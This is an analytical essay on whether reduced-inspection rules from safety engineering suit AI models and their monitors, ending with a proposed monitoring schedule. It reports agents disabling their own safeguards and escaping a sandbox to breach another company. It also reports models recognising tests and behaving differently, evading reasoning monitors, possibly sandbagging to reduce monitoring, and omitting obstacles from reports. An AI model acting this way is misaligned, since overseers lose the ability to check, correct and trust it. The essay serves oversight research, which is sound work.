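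The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combines several triggers for reviewing risk. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. They carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and run lighter tests during development at points they define themselves, for example by time or computing power. For their most capable models, they also update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, unless an exception applies. They must update it sooner if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, perhaps because of further training, new tools or a serious incident.

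The code also allows something like an earned reduction in checking. A company can skip outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model has to score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, raise no materially different risks and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous. The older model must have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the code appeared. This last condition should stop a company from comparing each model only with the previous one while small changes add up to a large one.

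The amount of protection this gives depends on the benchmarks. If they cannot detect a dangerous ability, two models may get the same score even though only one has it. The rule is safest for minor updates, where the company knows what it changed and has little reason to expect new abilities.

After a worrying test result, a company usually strengthens its safeguards but does not shorten the time to the next test by a set amount. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make biological or similar weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. An owner of safety valves who followed the same principle would shorten the test interval whenever the test record was too limited to show that the valves were good enough.

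## How far the engineering rules carry over to AI components

Relaxing the checks on an AI system after a good record relies on the same five assumptions as testing a valve less often: the component stays the same, separate units fail independently, testing doesn't change how the component behaves, the conditions of use stay roughly constant, and somebody notices when a failure occurs. Experiments and incidents from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt each of these assumptions for AI.

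### Updates

A valve changes slowly, as its seals harden or its stem corrodes, but an AI component can change suddenly when the supplier replaces the model or the owner edits its instructions (the prompt) or its tools. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how suppliers alter a model's weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that customers' programs call. Routing errors alone have affected up to 16 percent of requests.

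One experiment seems to have detected an unannounced change in an AI component. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an evaluator and measured its influence on agents that adapt to it. In May 2026 the measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June the researchers repeated the procedure with the same dated version of the model and got zero in all eight runs. They concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model without notice. This is a single case, and a change in the serving software might have had the same effect. Either way, the May results no longer applied to the component customers were using.

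Announced updates can also make a model worse in some respects while most results hold steady. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the company's system card (the safety report published with a new model), quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But they more often left known obstacles out of their reports, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals after finding them less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Owners can't rely on retesting only the cases that look vulnerable, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to predict which answers an update will make worse.

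NERC's rule for relays excludes malfunctions that a firmware upgrade can correct. Applied to an AI component, the same rule would exclude most of the failures that matter.

The simplest remedy is to restart the record after every change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes this for AI agents whose monitor compares their reasoning with an approved baseline. When the supplier releases a new version, the organisation suspends the agent, discards the baseline and revalidates the agent before reinstating it. The proposal allows no waivers for agents in Tiers 1 and 2.

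An owner who wants to keep some credit from the old record can measure how much has changed. *RADE* (2026) suggests testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, and calculating

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g is the outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus D. Suppose the old version handled 30,000 requests without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at 0.01 percent. The owner replays 1,000 requests and every outcome stays the same, so D is at most 0.3 percent. The new version's failure rate could then be as high as 0.31 percent.

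However long the old record is, it is therefore worth no more than the replay. Software can compare the outcomes of a replay, whereas somebody has to judge whether each answer to a new request is right. But as *RADE* points out, the comparison misses a change in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same.

### Copies of one model

Twenty-five valves of one type share a design, but each has its own seal, which can fail independently. Copies of an AI model are identical, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. A million runs are therefore a million demands on one component. They can show how often the model fails on ordinary inputs, but they provide little evidence about inputs that did not occur.

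*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much extra copies add when AI models forecast the answers to 50 questions. If errors have an average correlation of ρ, then N forecasters are worth

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5. A market of ten copies answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2 percent for a single model, a difference within the margin of error.

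Using different models helps, but models from different suppliers still make correlated errors. Across model families, the correlation in the same study was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably exaggerate the shared faults, because the study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and when an unlikely event happens, all good forecasters are wrong in the same direction.

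Programming gives cleaner evidence because a program either passes a test or fails it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of 12 models and 224 problems in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Littlewood and Strigini reported a similar pattern in programs written by separate human teams. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave together instead of counting suppliers.

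Shared blind spots matter most when one model monitors another. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action in one task out of 1,000, and its monitor misses 10 percent of dangerous actions in a general test. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in 10,000 tasks. If the monitor shares the agent's blind spots and misses half of this agent's dangerous actions, one gets through every 2,000 tasks. The owner should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own dangerous actions.

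### Tests that a model can recognise

If a technician greases a valve before a test, the result no longer shows how the valve would have performed in service. An AI model may distort the result itself, by detecting that it is in a test and responding differently. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify the same 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model scored highest.

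Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered some of these scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's own traffic. The experiment also measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

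Unprompted remarks about being tested are a poor substitute for asking a model directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5 percent. But the rate of unprompted remarks fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent, so counting only those would have made the problem appear to be shrinking.

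Several results suggest that models look safer than they are when they recognise a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that reduced covert actions by its o3 model from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent. The company warns that better recognition of tests may explain part of the improvement.

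Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signals of being tested. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but other results hardly changed, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that suspicion of a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also be suspicious in real use. A similar experiment on the later Mythos Preview also increased misuse, but misaligned behaviour remained below Opus 4.6's normal level, according to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*.

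In the largest comparison with real use, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) examined whether six OpenAI models, acting as agents, respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, whereas most people had feared they would do better. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and 5 to 23 percent of real ones. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports these figures.

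Hsu and Arnesen found that the models' success depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded 61 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because a genuine warning can look like a trick. In a further experiment, telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose did. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and all six models came from one company.

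A test can err in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier work in which changing a model's awareness of being evaluated shifted its behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Tests still help to compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, but it warns that a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

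A clean test record can be dangerously misleading if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, n clean results count as only (1 − r)n. If r is 45.5 percent, 60 clean tests count as about 33, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5 to 9 percent. If the model recognises every test, the record gives no bound. The owner therefore needs evidence from real use before easing the checks, and has to compare that evidence with the test results again for each new model.

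### Rare triggers and changing conditions

In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this model did no worse than the ordinary one on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such things if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and it could clearly see a grader. The experiment shows that a model can have a serious fault that appears only under narrow conditions, but not how common such faults are in released models.

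If a trigger occurs on average once in 100,000 uses, a record of 30,000 uses has a 74 percent chance of not including it, while a record of a million uses would almost certainly include it. These figures hold only if the trigger occurs by chance. Unlike a valve, an AI component may have hostile users who discover the trigger and supply it at will.

The tasks people give a model also change. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model for long-running tasks after several incidents, then built new tests from the failures. The company concluded that tests should match real use in task length as well as type. A model's record on ten-minute tasks is weak evidence about how it will do on day-long ones, just as the 200 actuators' record up to 5,000 hours did not show what would happen at 9,000.

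Medical AI can deteriorate even if nobody changes the software. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), studies of models that predict patients' outcomes show that performance can fall significantly unless hospitals regularly recalibrate or revalidate them. One cause is a change in the patients. Suppose a model misses 2 percent of cases in younger patients and 10 percent in older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 20 to 50 percent, the overall miss rate rises from 3.6 to 6 percent. A hospital that records results by age can predict this increase from the old data.

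The other cause is a change in the relation between a patient's data and the outcome, perhaps because a new treatment has made a once-dangerous result harmless. Old data cannot reveal this change, so the hospital needs to keep sampling new cases and learning what happened to those patients. Each outcome may take months to learn.

### Monitors that fail silently

A monitor that raises no alarms may have nothing to report or may have stopped working. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had turned off safeguards (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*), and the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its internal agents. A disabled monitor is itself a hidden failure, and the days without alarms that follow are wrongly counted as evidence of safe operation.

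Waiting for a real alarm is too slow a way to check that a monitor works. If agents do something dangerous once a month on average and a working monitor catches 80 percent of those actions, it has a 20 percent chance of raising no alarm in two months.

OpenAI has tried something close to a proof test. Its agents had earlier escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach. This is good evidence that the monitoring would catch the same behaviour again, but it is only one case, and OpenAI already knew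 about it when it tested the new safeguards.

A real demand on the monitoring followed in September, when a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

A monitor can also get worse when only the agent changes. As thezvi notes, the GPT-6.2 system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in at least some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An owner who restarted the record only when the monitor changed would miss such a decline.

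### Inspecting someone who knows the schedule

Economists have long studied how people and firms respond to inspections. For example, a firm may pollute when it expects no visit. Harrington (1988) tried to explain why many firms obey regulations although inspections are rare and fines are low. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, describe Harrington's model, in which the regulator divides firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves them between the groups according to what inspections find.

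Suppose complying costs a firm $10,000 a month. In the strict group, the firm has a 50 percent chance of an inspection each month and pays a $12,000 fine if the inspector finds a violation. In the lenient group, the chance is 10 percent and there is no fine, but a violation moves the firm to the strict group. A clean inspection in the strict group returns it to the lenient group.

The expected fine in the strict group is only $6,000 a month, so a firm that considered only the current month would never comply. But a firm that complies in the strict group and violates in the lenient one spends only one month in six in the strict group. This costs it about $1,700 a month on average, compared with $6,000 if it always violates, so the prospect of lighter inspection makes it comply.

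The same firm violates the rules in the other five months out of six. Lighter inspection is a reward partly because it lets the firm get away with more, and a good record in the strict group is no evidence that the firm will behave well in the lenient one. The model may also describe real firms poorly. In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory experiment, behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold if firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs.

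Harrington's model deals with how often to inspect. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask whether the firm should know when. In their model, a firm's quality rises and falls and depends partly on its hidden effort. Each inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the quality to the public. The best schedule depends on what the regulator needs:

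- If the regulator mainly wants information, inspections should come at fixed intervals, because there is little to learn soon after the last one.
- If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working, inspections should be random, with the same chance at every moment, so that it is never safe to relax.
- If both matter, the firm gets a fixed "holiday" after each inspection. The regulator then inspects some firms at once and the rest at random.

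Ordinary safety components belong in the first category, and testing them at random times would make them less safe. If tests come at random with an average interval of T, a failure is more likely to fall in one of the long gaps, and the PFD is LT instead of LT/2. For Lundteigen and Rausand's component, random tests once a year on average would give a PFD of about 1.75 percent instead of 0.9 percent.

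Random checks suit an AI system to the extent that the model, or the company behind it, responds to the schedule. A company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. There is also some evidence that models behave differently when they are told they may be monitored. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. When told that someone might be monitoring them, they followed the rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model. The experiment used written dilemmas and an explicit cue, and the models were not the most capable available. According to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari), Anthropic has also warned that a model could deliberately underperform in tests to reduce the monitoring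 it faces.

In Harrington's model, an agent of this kind needs enough checking during the lenient period to make violations unattractive then too. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) studies a different case, in which bad news leads to dismissal. While no bad news arrives, the best monitoring becomes less frequent but more informative. For an AI system with a good record, this would mean replacing many quick checks with fewer thorough ones, rather than simply checking less.

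### A schedule for one AI monitor

The following schedule is an inference from the engineering evidence, not a published or tested standard, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a company's coding agents take 50,000 actions a week. An AI monitor blocks the actions that look dangerous, and people review a random sample of the rest.

1. **Entry test.** Before the monitor goes into use, the company gives it 60 new planted cases, which are simulated dangerous actions. It may miss at most one.
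2. **Planted cases in use.** Software inserts ten planted cases a day at random times, however good the record.
3. **Earned reductions.** People start by reviewing 2,000 allowed actions a week. After 6,000 reviews without a dangerous action, they review 1,000 a week, and after 12,000 in total, 500.
4. **Minimum sample.** The number never falls below 500 a week, or 1 percent.
5. **Cap.** The company repeats the entry test at least every 13 weeks, with kinds of dangerous action that it has not used before.
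6. **Tightening.** If reviewers find one dangerous action that the monitor allowed, or the monitor misses three planted cases in a week, reviews return to 2,000 a week the same day and the count restarts.
7. **Restart.** After any change to the model, prompt or tools of either the monitor or the agents, the company goes back to the entry test and a count of zero.

If the monitor misses one of 60 planted cases, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 8 percent. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1 percent has a 12 percent chance of failing the entry test and a 3 percent chance of triggering the tightening rule in any week. If its miss rate rose to 10 percent, it would trigger the rule within a week about 98 percent of the time. If the monitor stopped working, it would miss its third planted case after about seven hours on average.

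The entry test is demanding by current standards. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code has a 17 percent miss rate, and a monitor with that rate would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. A company could accept a weaker monitor, but it would have to rely more on other protection.

Human review works more slowly than the planted cases, but it can reveal dangers that nobody thought to plant. At 2,000 reviews a week, reviewers see one allowed action in 25, so on average 25 dangerous actions get through for each one they see. At the minimum sample, 100 get through for each one they see, or 143 for each one they recognise if they recognise only 70 percent of the dangerous actions they see. This may be tolerable for deleted files, but not for actions that could do irreversible damage, so for those the company has to limit what the agents are able to do. It should also plant cases among the reviewers'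 samples, as airports do for baggage screeners, to measure how many the reviewers miss.

Even after 12,000 clean reviews, as many as one in 4,000 allowed actions could be dangerous, which would mean 12 a week. The reductions in step 3 are therefore a way to allocate reviewers' time and do not show that the agents are safe.

Planted cases must look real. The company can make them from altered records of its agents' work, then check whether a separate model can pick them out from ordinary traffic, much as Li and colleagues did with tests. If that model does clearly better than chance, the monitor may be able to recognise them too. The software must also discard each planted action before it can run, even if the monitor allows it.

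Several steps have published counterparts. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets set standards, and *Recursive Governance* has the same kind of restart. For step 5, a company could use auditor agents like those OpenAI describes instead of a fixed list of new cases. These agents change the task after each attempt to find ways to make a model misbehave. The minimum sample follows NERC's relay rule, and the quick return to full checking follows factory acceptance sampling.

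How much work the schedule saves depends mostly on how often the company updates its models. Reviews can fall to 500 a week after nine weeks at the earliest. With an update every six months and no failures, people would review about 790 actions a week on average, 61 percent fewer than without any reductions. With monthly updates, they would review about 1,700, only 15 percent fewer.
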